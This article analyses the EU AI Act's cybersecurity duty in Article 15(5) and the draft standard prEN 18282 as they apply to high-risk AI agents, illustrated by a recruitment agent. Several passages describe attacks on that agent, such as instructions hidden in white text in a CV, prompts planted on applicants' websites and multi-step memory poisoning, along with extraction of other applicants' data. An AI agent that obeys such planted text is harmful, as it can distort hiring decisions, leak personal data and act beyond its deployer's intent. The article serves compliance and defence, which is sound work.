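# Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI agents under the EU AI Act

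## The AI Act's high-risk rules and how an AI agent works

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people there use what their systems produce. Article 15(5) requires systems that the Act classes as "high-risk" to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance.

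An AI agent is an AI system in which a model, usually a large language model, plans steps, calls software tools and acts on other systems with little human approval. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that lawmakers settled the Act before such agents came into wide use. It is therefore unclear how well the Act's security rule fits them. That depends partly on which agents the rule covers and partly on how they work internally.

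### Risk tiers and the two routes into the high-risk class

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, describes four levels. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet a long set of requirements, including Article 15(5). The third carries mainly transparency duties, such as letting people know that they are talking to a chatbot. The fourth covers most software with some AI in it and carries almost no obligations. Article 15(5) applies only to the second level, so an agent outside that level can be easy to attack without breaching it, though other laws may apply.

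Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Under the first, in Article 6(1) and Annex I, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI that steers a surgical robot is a typical example. A 2026 amendment narrowed this route slightly, so AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

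The second route, Article 6(2) read with Annex III, depends on what the system is used for rather than on its connection to a product. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Within each area it lists particular uses, and only those count unless the Commission formally amends the list. If an agent that does office work is high-risk, it will usually be by this route.

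Both routes depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that its developer describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This is easy to establish for a narrow product but much harder for an agent sold as a helper for any office task. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if the developer presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban on hiring uses in the terms of service would not help a company whose advertisements show the product sorting CVs. Read literally, the guidelines would put many general-purpose office agents in the high-risk class, probably including some whose developers have never thought of themselves as selling high-risk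 systems.

A system can match a use in Annex III and still escape. Article 6(3) allows an exemption where the system does one of four modest things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
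- it prepares the ground for an assessment still to come.

The developer assesses whether one of these exemptions applies, subject to oversight by national authorities. All of them require that the system does not materially influence the decision, and the European Commission interprets them narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but software that marks the same documents as "useful" or "less useful" for the official cannot, because it makes value judgements. Systems that profile people never qualify. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Adding a human reviewer does not make a system exempt either, since the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

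These readings carry weight with regulators but are not law. The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 6 means. According to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. In early December the draft was still the current version.

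### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, and the distinction matters more for agents than for most software. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is what someone actually uses, which combines the model with its interface, its settings and its connections to other software. The Act also has a category called the general-purpose AI model, with its own chapter of duties, for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies build on.

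Under the AI Act, an agent is an AI system. Most companies build their agents on another firm's model, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model and the agent are then regulated separately, possibly with a different company responsible for each. The model's developer has the duties in Chapter V, on general-purpose models. If the agent is high-risk, the company behind it has the duties in Chapter III, which include the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5).

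The Act calls that second company the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. An employer that buys a recruitment agent is a deployer, while one that builds an agent for its own personnel department is both provider and deployer. A deployer may also take on the provider's duties after the sale if it changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one.

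Chapter III sets out what a high-risk system must achieve but mostly leaves open how to engineer it. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. In practice, an authority that doubts the system then has to show what is wrong with it. Providers may prove compliance in some other way, but they must then argue that their own method is good enough, which few will want to do for a subject as unsettled as AI security.

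The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, had reached public enquiry by May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

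### When the rules apply

Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and formally as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review (2026). The reasons given in its recitals are the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which together would have raised compliance costs disproportionately.

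The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk through the product route of Annex I. Article 15 is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so Article 15(5) binds no one until 2 December 2027. The amendment moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission has to write equivalent ones into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

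A grace period applies to products already on sale. If a provider has lawfully marketed at least one unit of a given type and model of system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. This makes sense for an X-ray machine, but makers of agents add tools and replace the underlying model every few months. If such changes count as significant, few agents will stay exempt for long.

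### Agents have no category of their own

The Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues regard this as a deliberate choice by the legislators, who defined AI systems by what they do so that the law would not need a new definition for each new architecture. The Act's definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent meets every part of this definition. It acts with some autonomy, adjusts its plan to the results of earlier steps, and influences its environment when it sends an email or changes a database record.

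Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues stress that this does not settle whether they are high-risk, and many are not. A customer service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds has transparency duties and little else, unless its provider ties it into decisions about credit or insurance. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software is in much the same position, even though it may have access to a company's entire infrastructure. An invoice-processing agent can trigger payments without being high-risk, while an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk. The Act classifies systems by their effect on people's safety and rights, which matches an agent's power over computers only loosely, a slightly odd result from a security point of view.

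As of early 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, had published no guidance specific to AI agents. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 include a short passage on them. When the joint output of several components materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission treats the whole configuration as one system for classification, and it expressly applies this to agentic systems that work through linked actions. A provider therefore cannot split an agent into modules that look harmless and claim the Article 6(3) exemption for each.

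### How an agent works

One example is a recruitment agent that a software company has built on another firm's large language model and sells to employers. It reads CVs and applicants' web profiles, queries the employer's applicant database, ranks the candidates, books interviews and sends email.

The model at the centre of an AI agent takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Ordinary program code around the model, which engineers often call the scaffold, picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The scaffold also handles everything else the agent does, such as opening files and sending messages, because the model cannot do these things on its own.

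The scaffold supplies the system prompt, a text from the provider that opens every run. In the recruitment agent, this prompt might describe the agent's job, forbid using age or ethnicity to rank candidates, and list and describe the available tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a calendar booking. The model calls a tool by generating text in an agreed format that names the function and gives its inputs. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the function with its own permissions, and adds the result to the model's input as text.

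All this text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. Text outside the window has no effect on the next step. Because a model keeps nothing from one run to the next, many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes that the scaffold stores in a file or database and later loads back into the window. The recruitment agent might keep a note that this employer prefers morning interviews.

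Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to find the five best applicants for a planning job and set up interviews. The scaffold joins the system prompt and the request and passes them to the model, which generates a query to the applicant database. The database returns eighty records, which go into the context. The model then generates a call to open the first CV, and the CV's text is added to the context. The CV mentions a personal website, so the next call fetches that page. The model repeats this loop of reading, planning and acting for the other applicants, then generates, in order, a ranking, calendar bookings, five email invitations and a short report to the recruiter. Nobody approves any of these steps in this example, but agents differ in how often they stop for confirmation, from before every action to never.

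Just before the first invitation goes out, the context window holds the provider's rules, the recruiter's request, the employer's records and several documents written by strangers. The model processes them as one stream of tokens. The scaffold adds special markers to show where the system prompt ends, where the user's request begins and which passages came from a tool, and developers train their models to give the provider's instructions priority over text in a document. This works most of the time. But the markers are also tokens in the stream, and the priority is a tendency the model learned in training, so nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in a CV from shaping the next action in the same way as a sentence in the system prompt.

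A careful programmer sends a database the command and the data separately. The database interprets the command first, so it treats the data only as values, even if somebody has typed a command into the surname field. A language model has no equivalent step that determines which text counts as an instruction. Any hard limit on the recruitment agent therefore has to be enforced outside the model, in the scaffold, which can block a tool call whatever text the model has generated.

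### Why the recruitment agent is high-risk

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. This includes ranking applicants. The draft guidelines give the example of a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces a list such as a "top 5". The European Commission classes this tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override the list, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Another example is a tool that searches professional sites and an agency's own database for suitable people, and the recruitment agent performs both tasks.

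Several of the agent's other functions would be exempt if they stood alone. Under the draft guidelines, a system that only schedules interviews performs a narrow procedural task, and the guidelines treat software that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database or sends applicants an acknowledgement similarly. An agent that also ranks applicants is not exempt, even if most of its work is administrative. Ranking people on their skills and work history evaluates personal aspects of them, which is profiling, and profiling rules out the exemption. The Commission's approach is also to classify the functions together, because they are linked steps towards choosing whom to interview.

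Whether an agent is high-risk also depends on who uses it. An agent that helps a jobseeker tailor a CV to a vacancy, or ranks vacancies only for the jobseeker, falls outside point 4(a) because the employer does not control it and it is not part of the selection process. Article 15(5) would not apply to it, even if it ran on the same model as the employer's agent and had similar tools and weaknesses.

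If the employer's agent as a whole is one high-risk system, the natural reading is that all of it has to resist attack, including when it uses the calendar or sends email. A provider could easily overlook these functions, because it would naturally concentrate on the ranking. A scheduling product that the employer bought separately, and that has no influence on who gets an interview, would not be part of the high-risk system.

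## What Article 15(5) requires

The first of Article 15(5)'s three sentences requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The second requires technical security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. The third lists AI-specific attacks that those measures must address where appropriate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, did not change the wording.

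The cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5) is part of product safety law. Jugel's April 2025 presentation for the AI Office, *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, describes a high-risk system that is not cybersecure as "by definition, not safe" under the Act. Security is therefore a condition of selling the product. The provider of a recruitment agent, for example, cannot make up for weak security with accurate rankings.

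### The general duty of resilience

The Act does not define "unauthorised third parties". On a natural reading, a third party is anyone other than the provider, the deployer and the people who work for them, and is unauthorised if nobody in charge of the system has permitted what they are doing. A hacker who breaks into the applicant database clearly qualifies. A job applicant who hides instructions to the agent in white text in a CV probably qualifies too. This case is less obvious because the employer invites applicants to send in CVs, but that invitation does not permit them to change the ranking. A recruiter who uses her own login to push a friend up the list probably does not qualify, because she works for the deployer, and the employer would have to rely on its own access rules and logs to catch her.

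The Act defines "performance" as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. An attack that stalls the agent or makes its rankings worthless alters its performance. A changed ranking or a false email is an altered output. "Use" may be the most important word for an agent with tools. Someone who gets the recruitment agent to send spam from the employer's account has altered its use, even if its rankings are unaffected.

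A thief who copies an agent's files without changing how it runs does not alter its use, outputs or performance. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore read Article 15 as a rule about how a system behaves when someone interferes with it, which leaves out theft of the model. But the list in the third sentence of Article 15(5) includes confidentiality attacks, and recital 76 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also mentions attempts to compromise a system's security properties. (Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide courts, but they create no duties of their own.) One way to reconcile these passages is to read Article 15(5) as covering secrets that an attacker extracts by manipulating the AI system, for example by questioning it until it repeats another applicant's file. Ordinary theft from the provider's servers would then fall mostly under data protection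 law and general cybersecurity law.

Article 15(5) refers to vulnerabilities of the system. Recital 76 mentions training data, trained models, the system's other digital assets and the underlying computing infrastructure. In an agent, these include the scaffold, tools, stored memory and login credentials. They do not include the people around the agent, so a caller who persuades a recruiter to change the shortlist has not exploited a system vulnerability.

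Read alone, the security duty in Article 15(5) looks absolute. It requires systems to be "resilient" against attackers, whereas Article 15(4), on robustness, requires them to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out this difference in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The 2021 proposal used "resilient" for both duties, as the extract in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) shows, so the legislators softened the robustness duty and left the security duty as it was.

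Article 15(5) cannot require a system to withstand every attack, because nobody knows how to build connected software that does. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, and Article 8 takes account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Nolte and colleagues also tie "appropriate" to Article 9, under which a provider may sell a system if the remaining risk is acceptable. On this reading, a system can comply even if one attack succeeds, and can fail to comply even if none has. But Article 15(5) does not say "as resilient as possible", and that omission probably still matters. If the best available protection leaves applicants exposed to serious harm, the agent should not be on sale, even though the provider has done everything possible.

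### Measures that suit the circumstances and the risks

The second sentence requires providers to adopt technical solutions, and how much they must do depends on the "relevant circumstances" and the risks. The circumstances presumably include who can feed text to the agent, which tools it has and how often a person checks its work. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its risk management rules concern health, safety and fundamental rights. An attack that makes the agent quietly reject qualified applicants is therefore a much more serious risk than one that only raises the employer's cloud bill, though the latter may also alter how the system is used.

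Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15*, lists whether protections are "strong and appropriate" among the questions that need a contextual judgement. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the Act's robustness provisions insufficiently specified and questions how much detail the coming standards will add. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) examines whether an engineering team could implement each of Articles 8 to 15 as written for a system based on a language model, and lists the open-endedness of Article 15 among seven gaps. The Act provides somewhat less for measuring security than accuracy, because Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" but does not name cybersecurity. An agent that attackers can hijack in one of every fifty attempts might therefore meet or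 fail the requirement, depending on what they could do with it and how many attempts they get.

Nolte and colleagues also note that the robustness paragraph requires "technical and organisational measures", while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. A provider will still need some organisational measures, such as staff training, access policies or an on-call security team, because software alone can hardly investigate an attack or decide which rankings to redo. But the wording makes it difficult to argue that a written policy can replace a technical control.

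### The list of attacks

The third sentence lists five problems. The table gives an example of each for the recruitment agent and shows which of the five the Commission's 2021 proposal already listed.

| Problem | Example | In the 2021 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: manipulating the training data set | An outsider slips false hiring records into the data that train the ranking component | Yes |
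| Model poisoning: manipulating pre-trained components used in training | Someone publishes a doctored model, and the provider trains its own version from it | No |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion: inputs designed to make the model err | An applicant formats a weak CV so that the model scores it highly | Yes, without the words "model evasion" |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone questions the agent until it reveals other applicants' data | No |
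| Model flaws | The Act gives no explanation | Yes |

Article 15(5) lists "model flaws" alongside types of attack, although a flaw is not an attack, and Nolte and colleagues find the term's meaning unclear. It could mean any defect in a model, which would overlap with robustness. It more plausibly means defects that an attacker could use, because the whole paragraph is about outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities. The definition of model poisoning is also narrow. It covers pre-trained components "used in training", but many agent providers train nothing and only send text to another company's finished model. The draft standard, prEN 18282, defines several of these terms more fully.

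Such gaps matter less than they would in a closed list. The technical solutions "shall include" measures against the named problems, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that the list is not exhaustive. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page also introduces the attacks with "including". An attack that fits none of the five labels still falls under the general duty if an outsider uses it to exploit a vulnerability. The recruitment agent therefore has to be resilient against an instruction hidden in a CV, whether or not that instruction counts as an adversarial example. However, the provider loses guidance on how to deal with an attack if the list does not name it.

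"Where appropriate" applies to the whole list, so providers can judge which measures their system needs. For example, a provider that trains nothing itself has no training set to protect, although it depends on whoever trained the model. The measures are still not optional, and a provider that has done nothing about a realistic threat of attack will have to justify the omission if an authority asks.

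The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, but the Act does not explain any of the five verbs. For the CV with hidden text, prevention could mean removing the text before the model reads it, and detection could mean an alert when the agent's next action is unrelated to its task. Responding means acting during the attack, perhaps by suspending the agent and cancelling its credentials. To resolve the attack, the provider would clean the agent's memory and have the affected rankings redone. "Control for" is the vaguest verb. It probably means limiting the harm from attacks that get past the other measures, for instance by capping how many emails the agent can send in an hour. The list suggests that legislators expected some attacks to succeed. The verbs also imply work after the sale, because a provider cannot respond to attacks on a product it no longer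 monitors.

### How the text grew between 2021 and 2024

In 2019, before the Act was proposed, the Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines that treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness and safety". The April 2021 proposal put cybersecurity in its own paragraph, then numbered 15(4), so older papers cite that number. It required systems to resist attempts to alter their use or performance, but the measures only had to "prevent and control for" data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws.

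The adopted text added "outputs" to the general duty. It also added the verbs "detect", "respond to" and "resolve", and the two kinds of attack missing from the original proposal. Most of these additions come from the European Parliament's negotiating position, which the plenary endorsed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council had settled its own position on 6 December 2022, and the two institutions agreed on a common text on 9 December 2023.

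The additions brought the list closer to the attacks that machine-learning researchers were then studying. The 2021 list was written for systems that classify images or score loan applications. The additions improved it for those systems and extended it to models built on other people's components. Legislators did not add prompt injection, although researchers had described it by September 2022. The word "outputs" does help with agents, because an agent's tool calls are outputs of the model, and the extra verbs suit a product that acts for hours without supervision.

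### Cybersecurity and robustness

According to Nolte and colleagues, robustness under Article 15(4) concerns unintentional problems, while cybersecurity under Article 15(5) concerns deliberate attacks. If the agent misreads a CV because somebody scanned it upside down, that is a robustness failure, but it is a security failure if the applicant designed the page to confuse the agent.

Nolte's division between robustness and cybersecurity is the better reading of the law. Only Article 15(5) mentions anyone trying to cause harm, and it would be largely redundant if robustness already covered attackers. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, count deliberate subversion under robustness, and machine-learning researchers commonly use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to attack. Article 15(4) gives this broader meaning some support, because it mentions faults that arise from a system's interaction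 with people or other systems. An engineer's report headed "robustness" may contain the evidence that a provider needs for Article 15(5).

The label determines whether the duty is to be "resilient" or "as resilient as possible", and whether the text expressly mentions organisational measures. It also affects how a provider can prove compliance. Under the new Article 42(3), a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Under Recital 77, this does not extend to the robustness and accuracy requirements.

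Whether an agent has been attacked often depends on someone's intent, which the provider cannot see. Suppose an applicant's website contains the sentence "please write to me before reading further", and the agent sends an email. The applicant may have written the sentence for human visitors or planted it for machines, and only the second would be an attack. Because the agent behaves the same way in both cases, a sensible provider would test for that behaviour without spending long on motive.

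### Why the duty attaches to the whole system

Article 15(5) imposes its duty on "high-risk AI systems", and the model is only one part of a system. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, builds its guidance on this point. It sets out four principles:

- The duty falls on the complete AI system, and the model and other parts inside it have no separate duty of their own.
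- Compliance requires a security risk assessment that takes the design of the system into account.
- Providers need a continuous approach that combines established cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI.
- The available methods for securing AI models have limits.

In the first and last principles, the European Commission's researchers accept that a system can comply even though its model remains vulnerable, as long as other measures effectively reduce the risk. The recruitment agent's provider therefore does not have to find a language model that never obeys a hidden instruction. It could instead have the scaffold block email to any address outside the applicant database, or require a recruiter to approve each message. However, an agent built on an unusually resistant model can still fail the requirement if the scaffold stores its passwords where any tool can read them.

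The report also concludes that compliance "may not be feasible" for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. Since the Act prohibits selling non-compliant systems, the provider would have to keep such a system off the market or remove functions until the remaining risk was acceptable.

The Joint Research Centre wrote this about the 2021 proposal, three months before the legislators agreed on the final text, and its report is not binding. Its central argument still holds because the adopted paragraph still addresses the system. But the final list is longer, and it requires measures against "AI specific vulnerabilities" where appropriate. A provider that leaves the model unchanged and puts every safeguard around it may have to show that those safeguards address the model's weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues, who worked from the adopted Act, also discuss the distinction between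 systems and models. The paragraph's wording is not entirely consistent, since the general duty refers to systems while adversarial examples are defined by the mistakes of "the AI model".

### Risk management and disclosure

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, adopt measures against them, and repeat this throughout the system's life. The provider must consider both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. In product safety law, the idea usually concerns careless customers, and how far it extends to criminals is debatable. It more easily covers applicants who try to game screening software, because employers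 can foresee that behaviour. An exchange of messages between the recruitment agent and an applicant's own agent fits the definition almost word for word.

*Governance-as-Code* objects that providers cannot foresee every risk of a generative system, because abilities such as tool use may appear in large models without any sign of them in smaller ones. This is a difficulty for a company training a new model, but a company building an agent on a finished model is better placed to foresee risks, since it chooses the tools itself and can test the combination before selling it. It loses some of that advantage whenever the model's developer replaces the underlying model.

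Article 9 also sets an order for responding to risks. The provider must first eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when it could have fixed the problem itself. For example, if the agent does not need to send attachments, the provider should remove that ability before it considers advising recruiters to check the outbox.

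Article 15 contains no pass mark, but Article 9 requires the provider to set one. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. For an agent, an obvious measure is the attack success rate, here the share of attack attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal. An authority could then examine both the result and the threshold, and the provider would have to justify a lenient threshold.

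Article 13 gives the deployer a right to some of this information. The instructions for use must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and validated and that the deployer can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. An employer should learn from them, for example, that the provider tested the agent only on CVs in English, or that its protections may not hold if someone connects another tool. The Act does not prescribe how to express a level of cybersecurity. A statement such as "We follow industry best practice" would give the employer almost no information and probably would not satisfy the Article. Listing every weakness would help attackers, so providers will probably choose a level of detail between the two.

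### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Before selling the agent, the provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the cybersecurity measures, the use of pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, and signed and dated test reports. A provider that has not followed a harmonised standard must describe in detail how it met the requirements. The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, but it does not lower the security requirement for them.

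Conformity assessment is the process of checking a system against the requirements before sale. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider does this itself. It verifies its quality management system, examines its documentation, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. No outside body takes part, even if the provider has applied no harmonised standard. A provider may therefore interpret Article 15(5), choose its own threshold and declare that it has passed, and the first outsider to read the file may be an official investigating an incident.

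Among the systems listed in Annex III, notified bodies (independent assessors) have a role only for biometric systems. For AI in products under Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and that assessment includes Article 15. The amendment also introduced a list of codes that notified bodies use to declare which technologies they are competent to examine. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", a term the list does not define. This code will help with a biometric or medical agent, but not with the recruitment agent, which no notified body assesses.

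A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. An agent could therefore need one when its provider adds a powerful tool or changes the model, unless the provider planned and assessed the change in advance.

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and, since the amendment, small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The penalty rules do not name Article 15 but cover it through Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the high-risk requirements. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information, such as an exaggerated account of a system's security, carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

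The supervising authority depends on who built the model. The recruitment agent runs on another company's model, so a national market surveillance authority supervises it. The European Parliament and Council have given that job to the AI Office where the model's developer sells its own recruitment agent. The AI Office can also impose daily penalty payments on a company that ignores its orders. Either authority can have an unsafe system withdrawn from the market, which may be worse than a fine for a company with one successful product. When setting a fine, the authority must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and which technical and organisational measures the company had taken. The organisational measures that Article 15(5) leaves out can therefore still reduce the fine.

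## The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually called prEN 18282, is the draft standard for putting Article 15(5) into practice. It gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the finished version in the Official Journal. If that happens, most providers of high-risk agents will probably use it as their working definition of adequate security. A working group of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote the draft. In May 2026 the two bodies sent it out for public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies of 34 countries collect comments.

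The German standards body DIN sells the full text from €149.80, according to its catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and roughly half of the definitions, and ends on page 13 of about 55. It shows which steps a provider must take and in what order, but only buyers can read the wording of the requirements, in clauses 5 to 12. The examples below therefore show what each step would plausibly involve for the recruitment agent.

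### The method in order

Under clause 6, the provider first identifies what the system is for, where it runs, and which assets matter for its security. A normative annex, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply, lists AI-specific assets. For the recruitment agent, the assets would presumably include the model, the system prompt and the stored memory. The provider would also record that strangers can feed the agent text through their CVs.

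Clauses 7 and 8 cover vulnerabilities and threats. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, such as the model's inability to separate instructions from data. A threat is something that could exploit that weakness, such as an applicant who writes instructions into a CV. The provider has to link vulnerabilities and threats to each other and to the measures that address them, which should make it harder to buy a security product before identifying the problem it needs to solve.

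Under clause 9, the provider decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept. These results feed into the wider risk management process that Article 9 of the Act requires, rather than a separate system. CEN and CENELEC are writing another standard, prEN 18228, for that wider process. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists both standards as still under development.

The draft contains two definitions of risk, which can lead to different results. One comes from the AI Act. The other, for "cybersecurity risk", comes from the Cyber Resilience Act and concerns loss or disruption from an incident, with a note about harm to an organisation. For example, an attack that makes the recruitment agent reject qualified applicants may do the employer little harm but deprive the applicants of a job. The introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so CEN and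 CENELEC probably intend the wider meaning. The free sample does not show which definition governs clause 9.

Clause 10, on measures, is the longest part of the draft, at about twelve pages. For each of the five problems named in Article 15(5), it has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. The draft defines "detect" to cover attempted attacks as well as successful ones. It defines "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of attacks over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. This supports reading "control for" in the Act as damage limitation.

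One clause, 10.6, covers threats to generative models, including large language models. Judging by the page numbers, it is about a page long at most, compared with more than two pages for data poisoning, and it has no subheadings for the five verbs. A short clause can still cover a lot if it refers to measures elsewhere, and the rest of clause 10 applies to language models too. But no heading in the table of contents mentions agents, tools or permissions, which is surprising in a text from May 2026.

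The last step, in clause 12, is for the provider to document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and to write the security part of the instructions for use. An official investigating the recruitment agent could then trace a safeguard to the threat that justified it.

### Testing

The testing requirements in clause 11 take up only about three pages. They include "life cycle triggers", presumably the events after which a provider must test. First release and retraining are obvious candidates. For an agent, connecting a new tool should be another, because it changes what a successful attacker can do.

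CEN-CENELEC distinguishes several types of test, including those for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks and confidentiality. Adversarial testing, in which the tester attacks the system with hostile inputs, has the most detailed headings. The provider identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and makes assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions can decide the result, and a provider that assumes the attacker knows little will make its system look more secure than it is. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute which inputs will mislead it instead of having to experiment and observe its answers. A job applicant sees almost nothing of the recruitment agent, but may guess which model it runs on and practise on the same model.

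Another heading is "composite and red-team testing". In red-team testing, people play the attacker and look for any way in, instead of working through a fixed set of cases. Composite testing probably means combining attacks, for example a CV that plants a false note in the agent's memory and a later email that uses it. This suits agents well because attacks on them often take several steps. But the heading shares page 39 with exploitation testing, acceptance criteria and the start of clause 12, so the section can hardly be longer than a paragraph or two.

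The same is true of the acceptance criteria, which determine whether a system passes. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but a fraction of a page is too little space for numerical thresholds covering recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The provider probably sets its own criteria and justifies them, as Article 9 already requires. Two providers could then measure the same thing, such as the share of attack attempts that succeed, get very different figures, and both claim to have followed the standard.

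### How the draft defines the attacks

The definitions are the most informative part of the free sample. The table gives those that matter most for agents.

| Term | Definition in the draft | Examples and notes in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to "significantly different and unwanted behaviour" | Noise patterns that mislead image recognition |
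| Model evasion | An attack in which the attacker can "alter correct behaviour" of the system "on specific input or classes of inputs" | None |
| Data poisoning attack | An attack that manipulates "data used to train the model" and so affects the system's behaviour, including poisoning of data used "during inference or retrieval processes" | Also called a "causative attack" |
| Confidentiality attack | An attack that compromises the system's confidentiality, for instance by "extracting, inferring, or reconstructing sensitive information" about training data, model parameters or proprietary behaviour, including system prompts | Model inversion, membership inference, model extraction |
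| Direct prompt injection | An attack that gives the system "crafted input containing instructions" directly, to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use | Mainly affects systems that interpret user input as instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | An attack that "embeds instructions within data that are later processed as input", with the same aim | Documents, web content, retrieved information |

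Model inversion reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and model extraction copies a model by querying it. All three were established research topics before language-model agents existed.

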